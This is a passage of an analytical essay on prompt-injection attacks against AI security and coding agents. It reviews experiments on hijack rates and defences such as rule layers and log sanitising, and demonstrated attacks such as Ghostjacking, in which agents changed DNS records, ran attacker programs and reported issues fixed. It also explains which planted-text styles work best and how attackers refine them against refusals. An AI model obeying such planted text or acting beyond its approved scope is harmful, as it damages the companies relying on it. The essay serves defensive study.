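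Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider values taking a file server offline at 100 points. Planted text works one time in five, so the attempt is worth 20 points on average. Deduct 5 points for preparing the text and 6 for the risk of being noticed, since the outsider has a 30% chance of being noticed and loses 20 points if that happens. The expected gain is 9 points, all of it marginal, because the outsider has no other way to isolate the server. Experiments have measured control rates for some agents, but the other quantities vary by attacker and target.

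An outsider can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would raise the chance of at least one success to 89%, but also the chance of being noticed at least once to 97%. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine their text, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

Outsiders usually stand to gain the most new actions from hijacking an agent, and planting text in a request they were already sending may take very little extra effort. The gain depends on the agent's tools. Hijacking a read-only triage agent gets them little more than a wrong verdict, but the agents tested in *LogJack* could run shell commands and change cloud resources, so hijacking one of those could give an outsider a foothold. Some gains are smaller than they look. For example, if a company locks accounts after repeated wrong passwords, an outsider can already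 lock out an employee without an agent's help.

The intruder on the accountant's laptop gains from planted text only when the triage agent would not have dismissed the alert anyway. If the agent already dismisses 60% of such alerts and planted text raises this to 80%, p is 20%, not 80%. The intruder also has more to lose than the outsider, because an analyst who notices the planted text may examine the laptop and end the intrusion.

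If the stolen account belongs to an analyst who can isolate machines, D is usually large. In the file server example, the account would work every time and require no extra resources to use. If the risk of being noticed were the same as with the hijack, isolating the server directly would be worth 94 points, compared with 9 for the hijack. But if defenders were certain to trace the isolation to the account, and losing the account would subtract 95 points, isolating the server directly would be worth only 5 points, 4 fewer than the hijack. A hijack can therefore be useful even if it doesn't let the thief do anything new, provided it doesn't also expose the account.

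Someone who has stolen the agent's own key can already make every call that the key permits. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy because the thief replays the credential from a different context. Defenders might notice the different context, or block the thief by accepting the key only from the agent's own servers. A hijack avoids both obstacles because the agent makes the call itself. It could also help a thief who has only one of the agent's several keys, but otherwise it adds almost nothing to what the stolen key allows.

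### When the attacker can instruct the agent

A thief with an analyst's account may not need to plant any text for the agent to read. ManageEngine, which sells a SIEM, notes in *AI prompt injection attacks* that instructing a security assistant directly usually requires some access to the security platform, which a compromised analyst account can provide. This leads to the containment argument that an analyst account able to instruct the agent already includes the agent's powers, so hijacking the agent adds nothing.

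The argument is strongest when the analyst has every permission that the agent has, because a thief with the analyst's credentials can then ignore the agent. But suppose a junior analyst can only search logs and close tickets, while the agent can also isolate machines. Whether the thief can isolate a machine then depends on whose permissions the agent uses when the request comes from the analyst's account.

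If the agent uses its own permissions, the thief can ask it to do things the stolen account can't. Siu and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for cases where an agent uses its permission on behalf of an authenticated user who lacks it. Their example is an employee who can't open the personnel database and asks an agent to show everyone's salary. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the junior analyst has the authority to isolate machines but not the permission. The containment argument still holds, and the junior account is more valuable to a thief than its listed roles suggest.

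A careful developer could prevent this by limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever instructs it, so the thief's request would fail. But when an alert starts the agent, no person is instructing it, so it might investigate with its own, broader permissions. Text planted in the alert could then trigger an isolation that the thief couldn't get by asking. In that design, the containment argument fails, and a hijack gives even someone with an analyst account a new power.

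Hijacking an agent doesn't give an attacker everything that an analyst's credentials would. The attacker doesn't get the analyst's mailbox or a place on the calls where defenders discuss their plans, both of which Octo Tempest used.

### Rules outside the model

These arguments accept that an attacker who controls the model might use any of the agent's permissions. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington's paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, describes Agent-Lock, a system meant to guarantee that some actions stay out of reach even then. Agent-Lock sits between the agent and the security tools. The agent has to write each proposal in a fixed format that specifies the action, the target and the supporting evidence. An ordinary program with no language model in it compares the proposal with written rules and company records, then allows the action, blocks it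 or refers it to a person.

The guarantee concerns Tier-0 systems, the ones whose loss would harm a company most. They include domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network. Agent-Lock blocks every disruptive action against a Tier-0 system, including isolation, shutdown and changes to access rules. Planted text may change what the agent proposes, but it can't change the rule or the list of Tier-0 systems, so no disruptive action against those systems can reach the security tools.

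Addington states three assumptions:

- The company's records label Tier-0 systems correctly. Agent-Lock treats any unknown system as Tier-0.
- The security tools carry out approved actions exactly, without side effects that Agent-Lock hasn't modelled.
- The attacker can manipulate at most one log record in each decision, and can't change Agent-Lock's code or the company's records of its systems.

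The limit of one log record matters little because Agent-Lock blocks the action whatever the logs contain. The same proof would work if the attacker had manipulated a thousand records. The guarantee depends much more on accurate records of the company's systems and on predictable tools. For example, if a domain controller runs as a virtual machine on a server that the company hasn't labelled Tier-0, isolating the server would also cut off the domain controller. Agent-Lock has another rule for such dependencies, but Addington's experiments didn't test it.

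The written rules also have to match the proof. Addington's proof covers revoking users and changing access rules, but the sample code in the paper's appendix checks only for shutdown and isolation. A company that copied the sample would get a weaker guarantee than Addington proves.

Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. Without Agent-Lock, a GPT-4 agent took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of the cases designed to trick it. With Agent-Lock, it took none, but its success rate on genuine threats fell from 98% to 94%. Besides applying the Tier-0 rule, Agent-Lock scores how trustworthy each source of evidence is. When Addington turned that check off, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded, so the rule doesn't explain all of the improvement. The proof doesn't guarantee that the trust scores will be right.

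*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that handle payments. The three agent toolkits in the study limited which tools a model could use, but by default none checked whether a particular call was authorised. In one demonstration, a toolkit carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate works the same way whatever caused the bad call, as long as no part of the policy comes from a model's output.

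Approved lists suit payments better than security work. A merchant may have only a few legitimate accounts, but a SOC can't list every hostile address that its agent might need to block. It can more easily list what the agent must never touch, as Agent-Lock does, but this leaves everything else less protected. Fixed rules can also have gaps. An early version of ScopeGate accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount, which got past its spending limit much as Cid's wildcard got past the address checks in DenyHosts.

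Rules like these limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't restrict someone who steals an analyst's account and calls the tools directly. If a senior analyst can still isolate a domain controller and the agent can't, stealing the analyst's account becomes the better way to cause that outage. However, the intruder on the accountant's laptop may only need an alert to be wrongly dismissed, and the Tier-0 rule doesn't prevent that because closing an alert doesn't disrupt a server.

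## How reliably planted text controls an agent: controlled experiments

The value of a hijack depends heavily on the control rate, and the 20% used so far was invented. Several research groups have measured the rate by planting text in logs or alerts, running a model over them many times and counting how often the text worked. Their results range from 0% to 96%. The groups tested different models and different ways of writing the text, and they defined success differently.

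### What counts as control

*LogJack*, published in April 2026, has the strictest count. It tested agents that debug cloud systems rather than investigate attacks. Its 42 entries imitate cloud logs, error reports and software build records. In 32 of them, the planted text contains a harmful command, such as one to give an account more privileges, copy data out, or download and run a program. The other ten are harmless controls that describe ordinary faults.

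Eight models with tools for reading records and running commands worked through every entry five times. Test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. A trial counted as a hijack only if the first dangerous command a model issued matched the planted one word for word. A looser count included trials with any dangerous command.

| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
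|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The harmless logs help separate the attacker's influence from the agent's usual behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so the looser count exaggerates the attacker's influence over it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the poisoned trials and in none of the harmless ones. The planted text apparently made it behave more riskily without letting the attacker choose what it did.

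Some results fall between the two counts. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. The attack would have succeeded only if the attacker's goal was to change that setting.

*LogJack* gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.9% to 91.2% for Llama's hijack rate. The interval treats the 160 trials as independent, but they are 32 texts tried five times each. In all five tries, GPT-4o resisted one obvious text and obeyed one disguised text. Repeats that agree like this add little information, so a new set of 32 texts could produce a rate well outside the interval.

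Barnes used a looser test in the January 2026 incident-response simulator. The planted texts came in three grades: obvious attempts to override the agent's instructions, contextual messages that fitted the incident, and complex ones that involved several steps or languages. Barnes counted a violation when an agent read the planted text and then called a tool with a detail found only in that text, such as a domain or machine name. Contextual texts caused violations in 15% of episodes for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. Obvious texts caused violations in 0% to 7% of episodes, and complex ones in 0% to 10%.

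A violation shows that the planted text affected what the agent did, but not that the attacker controlled it. Under this definition, an agent that searched the logs for a planted domain name would commit a violation, even though a careful analyst might run the same search. So would an agent that blocked the domain, whether or not the attacker wanted it blocked. The test also misses some successful attacks. If a planted note persuades the agent to leave an intruder alone, there may be no tool call to match, and the simulator's scoring doesn't penalise a failure to contain the real threat.

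The sample is also small. If all 40 episodes per model counted towards each rate, the gap between 15% and 25% would be only four episodes. Barnes lists 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level used, so the 40 episodes may include repeats. The rates are good evidence that contextual texts work better than obvious ones, which held for all four models, but weak evidence that one model resists contextual texts better than another.

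### Orders and false evidence

The same contrast is sharper in experiments that Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, synthetic logs of attacks such as credential stuffing and command injection. The model had no tools. In separate tests, it labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. Each combination of attack, defence and task used 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones.

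Planted orders to disregard its instructions never made the model label a malicious log harmless, even when it had no defences. Orders disguised as encoded data also failed every time. But when the planted text was written as if by someone senior on the security team, the undefended model labelled 68% of the malicious logs harmless.

The crude orders serve as a rough control. The model didn't dismiss any log containing one, so it could evidently recognise the attacks, and the false claim of authority probably accounts for most of the 68%. But a crude order might have made a log look more suspicious than it would have with no planted text.

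Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. Text that imitated the formatting around a log entry and supplied a forged conclusion changed 17% of the undefended model's labels but corrupted 96% of its summaries. The corrupted summaries left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, but none explicitly called the log harmless. A company that checked its agent's output only for wrong verdicts would miss nearly all of them. A responder who relies on the agent's summary to decide whether to approve an action might miss them too.

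In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain why false evidence can work where orders fail. They studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, starts with no inside knowledge of its target. It explores the target's public website and sends requests that cause errors, so that its text appears in the error logs. The text offers a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system, such as returning a program to an older version with a known security flaw.

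The agent has to find a cause and a repair. The attacker's text supplies both, so following it looks to the agent like doing its job. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking means meeting a goal through an unintended shortcut, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

The researchers tried three harmful repairs on three demonstration applications, using two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each combination five times, for 180 trials in total, and the agents adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials on GPT-4o and 84% on the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers then replaced their text with ten standard prompt injections and ran each three times against the combination that had been easiest to attack. None of the injections worked, and in 53.6% of these runs the agent recognised the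 text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposal matched the attacker's aim, even if no one carried it out. Another language model judged whether it matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The attack could still fail where a person must approve the repair. But the agents often added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, and these make a false diagnosis harder for a reviewer to reject.

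A security agent might do better than these repair agents. The applications in the experiment had no real fault. The attack tool's own requests had caused the errors, so the only alternative to the false diagnosis was that someone was probing the site. Repair agents may not look for probing, but a security agent is built to detect it. The 90% figure shows how persuasive a false explanation can be to an agent that needs one, but I would not expect the same figure for intrusion alerts.

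*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) found similarly high success rates in a task closer to a SOC's own work. It tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The text was meant to hide an attacker's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, and it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting a message across several log entries, which gets it past filters that inspect one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. The 83.4% figure is hard to apply to any one attacker, though, because it averages over all four aims, and hiding an intrusion may be harder or easier than raising a false alarm.

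### How much defences help

The simplest defence in these experiments was to instruct the agent to report its findings without fixing anything. In *LogJack*, seven of the eight models ran at least some planted commands when they were free to fix problems. With the instruction, all but one ran them in less than 2% of trials, and the exception, Llama 3.3, ran them in 30%. However, an agent with this instruction can't respond to an attack, and withholding the tools altogether would be a more dependable way to stop it running planted commands.

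Pandey and Bhujang tried defences that don't change the agent's job. Marking each log field as untrusted data cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%. The rate was 22% when they added a filter for suspicious phrases and 33% when they restricted the model to a fixed set of answers, so neither addition improved on marking alone. Restricting the answers can't stop the model from reading the false claim before it chooses an answer.

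Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with the strongest defence. Both averages include two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked. An attacker who used only the most effective method against summaries would still have corrupted 38% of them under the strongest defence.

*LogJack* found that Microsoft's and Google's cloud filters and an open-source classifier each caught at most one of its 32 harmful log entries. All three recognised the same texts without the surrounding log, so the timestamps and error messages were evidently enough to disguise an instruction. Karanjai and colleagues had more success combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks. Together these cut successful attacks by about 90%, though 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

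Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text from logs before the agent reads them. During setup, it sends a marker through every input it can find and records which log fields the marker reaches. Once the agent is in service, AIOpsShield replaces whatever appears in those fields with a neutral label. None of the team's attacks succeeded against it, although an attacker could still use a field that the setup missed.

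This suits IT repairs because the exact text a visitor typed rarely explains why a server failed. But a security agent that saw a neutral label in place of a web request couldn't tell an attempted database attack from a mistyped address. A SOC could hide some fields from the agent and show them to a person, but the agent would be less useful for alerts that depend on them.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and the leading developers have trained newer models to resist injection. They publish some of the results in system cards, their reports on models' safety tests. VentureBeat has warned against comparing figures across cards. OpenAI gave a score for resisting known attacks, Anthropic gave the success rate of an attacker that adapted as it went, and Google's card for Gemini 3 included no number.

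A benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, allows a fairer comparison. It contains about 1,800 attacks, selected from Gray Swan's public agent-hijacking contests, that had worked on several models. Each is meant to make an agent steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against that model on one try and 1.0% within 15 tries. The 15-try figures were 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, while most other companies' models fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

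The newer figures replace *LogJack*'s rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models, and Barnes's rates for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, as a guide to how often a leading model obeys a planted order to do something harmful. But the models behind the newer figures also have successors, in Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The older rates still matter to companies that haven't upgraded, and to those that run an open model on their own servers to keep their logs private.

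The 68% figure for suppressed logs and the 90% figure for accepted repairs also come from outdated models, but it is less clear what the rates would be for current ones. Those attacks relied on false evidence, while Gray Swan's benchmark concentrates on harmful actions. A model that refuses to send files to a stranger might still accept a forged note saying that an administrator had approved a login. Dismissing an alert is also normal for a triage agent, so training a model to avoid destructive actions is less likely to prevent it.

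The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, while a determined attacker would adapt. Anthropic's card includes a harder test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's additional injection detectors switched on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they mean to attack. That applies to outsiders targeting a company's private agent, but someone who buys the same security product as the target might be able to practise on it.

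A security agent may not always get an answer from the model its owner chose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company's safeguards send many cybersecurity queries to a less capable model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, unless the customer has qualified for adjusted safeguards. Logs full of attack commands could plausibly trigger this switch. In the tests of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about as often when Opus 4.8 answered (0.06% of runs) as when Fable 5.1 did (0.07%), though those attacks weren't written for security agents.

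### Several steps, several tries

An attack that needs an agent to do two things is harder than one that needs it to do only one. Suppose an outsider wants an agent to exempt a hacking tool from detection and then dismiss the alert about it. If each step works 20% of the time, and success at the first doesn't change the odds of the second, both work 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Three such steps would all work 0.8% of the time.

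Repeated tries, by contrast, raise the chance of success. As in the earlier example, ten independent tries at one step, each with a 20% chance of success, have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Ten independent tries at the whole two-step attack succeed at least once about 34% of the time. The chance would rise to about 80% if the attacker could tell when the first step had worked and then try the second step ten times, but someone planting text in a log often doesn't get that feedback.

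Real tries aren't independent. An average success rate of 20% could mean that every text works one time in five, or that one text in five always works and the rest never do. In the first case, ten tries with the same text give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. In the second, repeating a failed text never works, so the attacker has to write new ones. GPT-4o's consistent responses to two of *LogJack*'s texts look more like the second case. New texts can also all fail if the agent lacks the necessary tool or never reads the log field they are in.

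The automated attacker failed in all 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 in nine of the 40 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 9.26% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a row would have been about four in a billion. Some scenarios were evidently much safer than others, and persistence didn't help in the safest ones. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the chance of at least one success to 78.6%. With independent attempts, that chance would have reached 98% by the twentieth.

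Each attempt also leaves a record, because the attack works only if a logging system stores the text. An outsider normally can't delete that record, so an analyst or a better model can later find even a failed attempt in the SIEM. The analyst can then search for similar wording and other requests from the same source, so one discovery can expose the rest. The agent may also detect the injection immediately, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 71.9% of *LogJack*'s trials and Claude Opus 4.6 did in 80%. That would expose the attack quickly if somebody read the agent's remarks.

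Some attacks are noisy before they reach the agent. On one application, AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests to get its text into 29 log entries, and the alert that started the agent required more than 100 errors within a minute. That noise may not deter an outsider, since internet-facing servers receive hostile traffic all the time, but it would be a serious risk for an intruder who has spent weeks hiding inside a network.

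An intruder logged in to an EDR console has few of these problems. If they mistype a machine's name, they can see the error and try again. If each command works 99% of the time, a sequence of ten works about 90% of the time. With planted text that controls the agent 20% of the time, ten dependent steps would succeed about once in ten million attempts. A hijack therefore suits an attacker who needs one action, such as a dismissed alert, an isolated server or a command that opens a way in. An operation like Octo Tempest's, in which intruders look around, change settings and react to the defenders, would be very hard to run through text in a log.

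### Agents that make mistakes anyway

Some attackers don't need precise control of the agent. In Barnes's simulator, GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of episodes, but contextual texts affected its tool calls in only 25%. It typically began containment at step 4 of 15. Across the four models, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions came after the agent had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. Anyone who can trigger a convincing alert may be able to get such an agent to disrupt something without persuading it of any specific claim.

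That attacker can't choose what goes offline. The agent may isolate an unimportant laptop, or correctly isolate the machine the attacker is using, since all four models identified the real threat whenever they acted. Random disruption could still satisfy a vandal, or an extortionist who wants to show that the company's defences are unreliable, but it is of little use to an intruder who needs one particular server offline or wants nobody to look at the network.

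An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still be open to injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited the longest of the four agents before acting and had the lowest rate of wrong containment, at 45%. Obvious and complex planted texts never affected its tool calls, but contextual ones did in 20% of episodes.

Frequent mistakes by the agent also make a hijack harder to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planted text causes the agent to isolate the wrong machine in two of every 100 incidents. If the agent isolates the wrong machine by mistake in another 45, an attacker caused only about one wrong isolation in 23, and a busy team will reasonably assume the agent made an error. If the agent makes only two such mistakes, attackers caused half of the wrong isolations, and each one deserves an investigation.

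To find out whether planted text caused a particular mistake, investigators can rerun the agent on the same incident, with and without the text, and compare its decisions. They would need many reruns of each kind, using the same model version and logs, because a model can respond differently to identical input. They would need even more if the agent often makes the mistake without the text.

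## Hijacks demonstrated on working products

Most of those experiments did no real damage, because the models only gave opinions or test software intercepted their commands. Other researchers have hijacked agents connected to products that companies already use, and these agents changed settings, ran programs and exposed credentials. The researchers chose most of the set-ups themselves. Many of their targets were coding agents (which write and run software for developers) that someone had asked to do security work.

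### A blocked request that changed a company's DNS

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, the startup Tenet Security presented a group of attacks it calls Ghostjacking. In one, an outsider sends a company's website a request containing planted text, expecting Cloudflare, which filters the site's incoming traffic, to block it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall logs the blocked request word for word, including the planted text. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes that text for a security finding and "fixes" the problem by changing the company's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to find the company's machines. The company's web and email traffic can then go to the attacker, while the agent reports that it has resolved the issue.

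Tenet tested this attack on two agents, which some press reports treat as one. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* specifies what each agent did, including in Tenet's attacks on Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect errors and other records from running software.

| Service | What the attacker needed | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, live demonstration | The ability to send a web request | Cursor | Changed the DNS records |
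| Cloudflare, repeated test | The ability to send a web request | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Followed the planted text in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Datadog | A key visible in a website's code | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ran the attacker's software |
| Sentry | An identifier visible in a website's code | Sentry's own agent, Seer, followed by Cursor or OpenAI's Codex | Ran the attacker's software |

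Nine successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even the low end is far above the result in *LogJack*, where Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command. But *LogJack* averaged its results over many texts, while Tenet reported on one attack that it had developed for a conference talk. Tenet also described a way to improve such attacks, using one AI session to write the planted text and another as the target. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept. Anyone can buy access to a coding agent, so a real attacker could practise in the same way before targeting a company.

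The outsider in the Cloudflare attack starts with no access and gains the ability to change DNS records, which many analysts don't have. Stealing an analyst account that can only read the firewall's logs wouldn't give an attacker that ability. Stealing one that can edit the records would let the attacker change them immediately, without waiting for someone to ask an agent for a review.

The agent could make the change because it had permission to write to Cloudflare as well as read from it. In the live demonstration, Cursor used one connection to read the logs and another to change settings. According to Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026), a summary of VentureBeat's reporting, the agent in such an attack acts with credentials that someone gave it months earlier. Tymshare's compiler likewise acted under a licence it already had.

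Some agents use their user's login. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown warns of "attribution collapse", in which a company can't tell who is responsible for a change an agent made with a human's credentials. A thief who already has that person's account would gain no new power by hijacking the agent, but could become somewhat harder to trace.

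### Error reports from strangers

A website that uses Datadog can send it reports of errors in visitors' browsers, using a key that any visitor can copy from the website's code. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys and showed that a stranger could use one to submit a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the alert and ran the command it recommended. This gave the attacker's software access to cloud credentials and other secrets stored where the agent was running. Antipov (2026), in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку*, notes that Tenet did this under laboratory conditions.

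A thief with an analyst's Datadog account could have read the company's logs but normally couldn't have run software on an engineer's computer. That takes a different kind of access, such as an EDR account with a remote shell. Hijacking the agent made it possible because the engineer had let the agent both read Datadog's alerts and run commands.

The Sentry attack involved two agents, Seer and Cursor. Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who copies a public identifier, and Seer, its agent, analyses them. In Tenet's test, Seer read a false report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion. Cursor, which had asked Sentry for an analysis, trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's software. Antipov points out that the second agent didn't need to receive the original planted text.

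This weakens two defences discussed earlier. A filter that marks raw error reports as untrusted could miss the attacker's fix once another agent has included it in its analysis. A SOC that makes its triage agent read-only could also be exposed if a second agent acts on the first one's reports. The attacker would need to mislead only the agent that reads the logs to exploit the other agent's permissions.

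### How many companies are exposed

Tenet identified at least 48 organisations, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, whose Cloudflare set-ups might be open to the attack. According to Antipov, it found them through 73 publicly available items and estimated by extrapolation that more than 15,000 organisations may have this set-up. Tenet didn't hijack agents at those organisations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the still broader claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. But the article's figures measure only how many companies use the services, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. A Cloudflare customer is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's logs and can change something important. The 2,700 Datadog keys don't measure exposure either, because each key lets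 a stranger submit alerts, but the company may not have an agent that reads them.

Tenet has better evidence about real deployments from Agentjacking, its earlier attack on Sentry's customers. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on errors Tenet had planted. The confirmed cases ranged from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so Tenet presumably hadn't chosen those agents' permissions. The Hacker News (2026) gives a success rate of 85%. The planted errors were a test, though, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes stealing developers' secrets as something an attacker could do with a malicious package.

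Tenet also has a product to sell. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company launched in June to protect businesses from rogue agents. Its researchers told SC Media that "the real fix" is to monitor an agent while it runs and stop it before it acts, which is the kind of protection Tenet offers. This is a reason to be careful with the estimates of how many companies are at risk, though it doesn't cast doubt on the recorded DNS change. Tenet also has more reason to publicise attacks that worked than ones that failed.

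### A response system that blocked its own gateway

Xuan Dong Nguyen tested a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model reads logs, decides what to do and changes firewall rules without human approval. This system is closer to an autonomous security agent than the agents in Tenet's tests, which weren't built to run a SOC and needed a person to request each review. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking" because it targets the component that carries out decisions.

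The attacker in Nguyen's study has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity that a monitored machine logs. An intruder on the accountant's laptop could do this, and so could an outsider if the monitored machine is a server open to the internet. Nguyen ran eight scenarios covering four kinds of attack. With no defence, planted text hijacked the system in three scenarios. In one, the system blocked the network gateway, through which machines reach other networks. The attacker could have caused the same outage with an analyst account that had firewall rights, but didn't need one, and no member of staff had to start the agent.

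The gateway case closely resembles the old DenyHosts flaw, which also let outsiders choose what a program blocked. Nguyen's defence is similar to the DenyHosts fix, but it applies to every privileged action. Each detail of the action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that ordinary software has extracted from the log and labelled with its source. The system rejects details that come only from the model's free-text reasoning, which planted text may have influenced. If an attacker types the gateway's address as a username, for example, the system can't use it as the target of a block because it is in the wrong field.

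With the full defence, none of the eight scenarios ended in a hijack. The sample is small, and a defence that failed in one scenario out of five would still have about a 17% chance of passing all eight (0.8⁸). A system that refused every action would also have no hijacks, so the result doesn't measure how many justified blocks the defence lets the agent make. Nguyen cautions that the study covers only one model and one deployment.

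A stronger argument for the defence is that Nguyen's rule would reject any privileged action with a detail found only in planted text, the kind of influence Barnes measured. But a trusted field can still identify the wrong target. Many office networks send all their traffic through one shared address, so a log may correctly record that address as the source of an attack, but blocking it would cut off everyone who shares it. The rule also can't help when planted text persuades the agent to do nothing, because there is no action to check.

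A study at Salesforce should eventually provide broader evidence. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the same DEF CON conference, describes listing the fields that outsiders can write to and that survive storage in a production SIEM, then testing whether text in each field reaches and steers the agents that use the SIEM. This addresses Pandey and Bhujang's caution about relying on synthetic logs. The abstract lists four possible effects: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and tool calls chosen by the attacker. It doesn't give success rates or identify which effects proved realistic.

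### A code review that runs the attacker's program

Security teams also use agents to check other people's software for flaws before their company relies on it. *Double Agents* (2026), by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, introduced an attack on this kind of work called Friendly Fire. The researchers added files to an open-source library to make a malicious program look like a normal part of the project's own checks. When they asked an agent to test the library's security, it ran the program on the machine it was working from without asking for approval.

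The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to change it for the other models, all of which now have successors. Both products were in an optional mode where an automatic classifier approves commands it judges safe. The AI Now Institute says the attack succeeded "numerous times" but doesn't give a rate, so the result can't be compared with Tenet's nine in ten.

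In some runs, the newer models detected part of the deception but still ran the program. Sonnet 5 detected that the suspicious files weren't in the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it. Claude Code had previously stopped a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of another project told visiting agents to delete code. The difference fits the laboratory finding that plausible context works better than an overt instruction.

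To use Friendly Fire, an attacker must already be able to alter code that the target will review, either by publishing a malicious library or by breaking into a legitimate one. If the target installs the library without reviewing it, the attacker can put the malicious code in the library itself and doesn't need to trick an agent. The hijack therefore helps an attacker most against companies that review code first. It can also succeed earlier, because the attacker's program runs during the review, even if the company then rejects the library.

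A hurried human reviewer might make the same mistake, though AI Now didn't test human reviewers. An agent differs mainly in how often and how quickly it can make it. AI Now points out that some companies check software updates automatically, and an agent there could run the malicious program with no developer present. When a person starts the review, the agent runs on whatever machine that person chose, with access to the files and keys there. An attacker who stole an analyst's account would get that access only if the account could run commands on the machine, for instance through an EDR console.

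AI Now ended its demonstration once the program ran and didn't try to gain more rights or move to another machine. The Hacker News found no reports of criminals using the technique. The program ran directly on the host in the tested set-up, but a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted software, could have contained it. AI Now replies that sandboxes have flaws too and cites two in Claude Code's own sandbox from 2026, but it didn't combine either with its attack.

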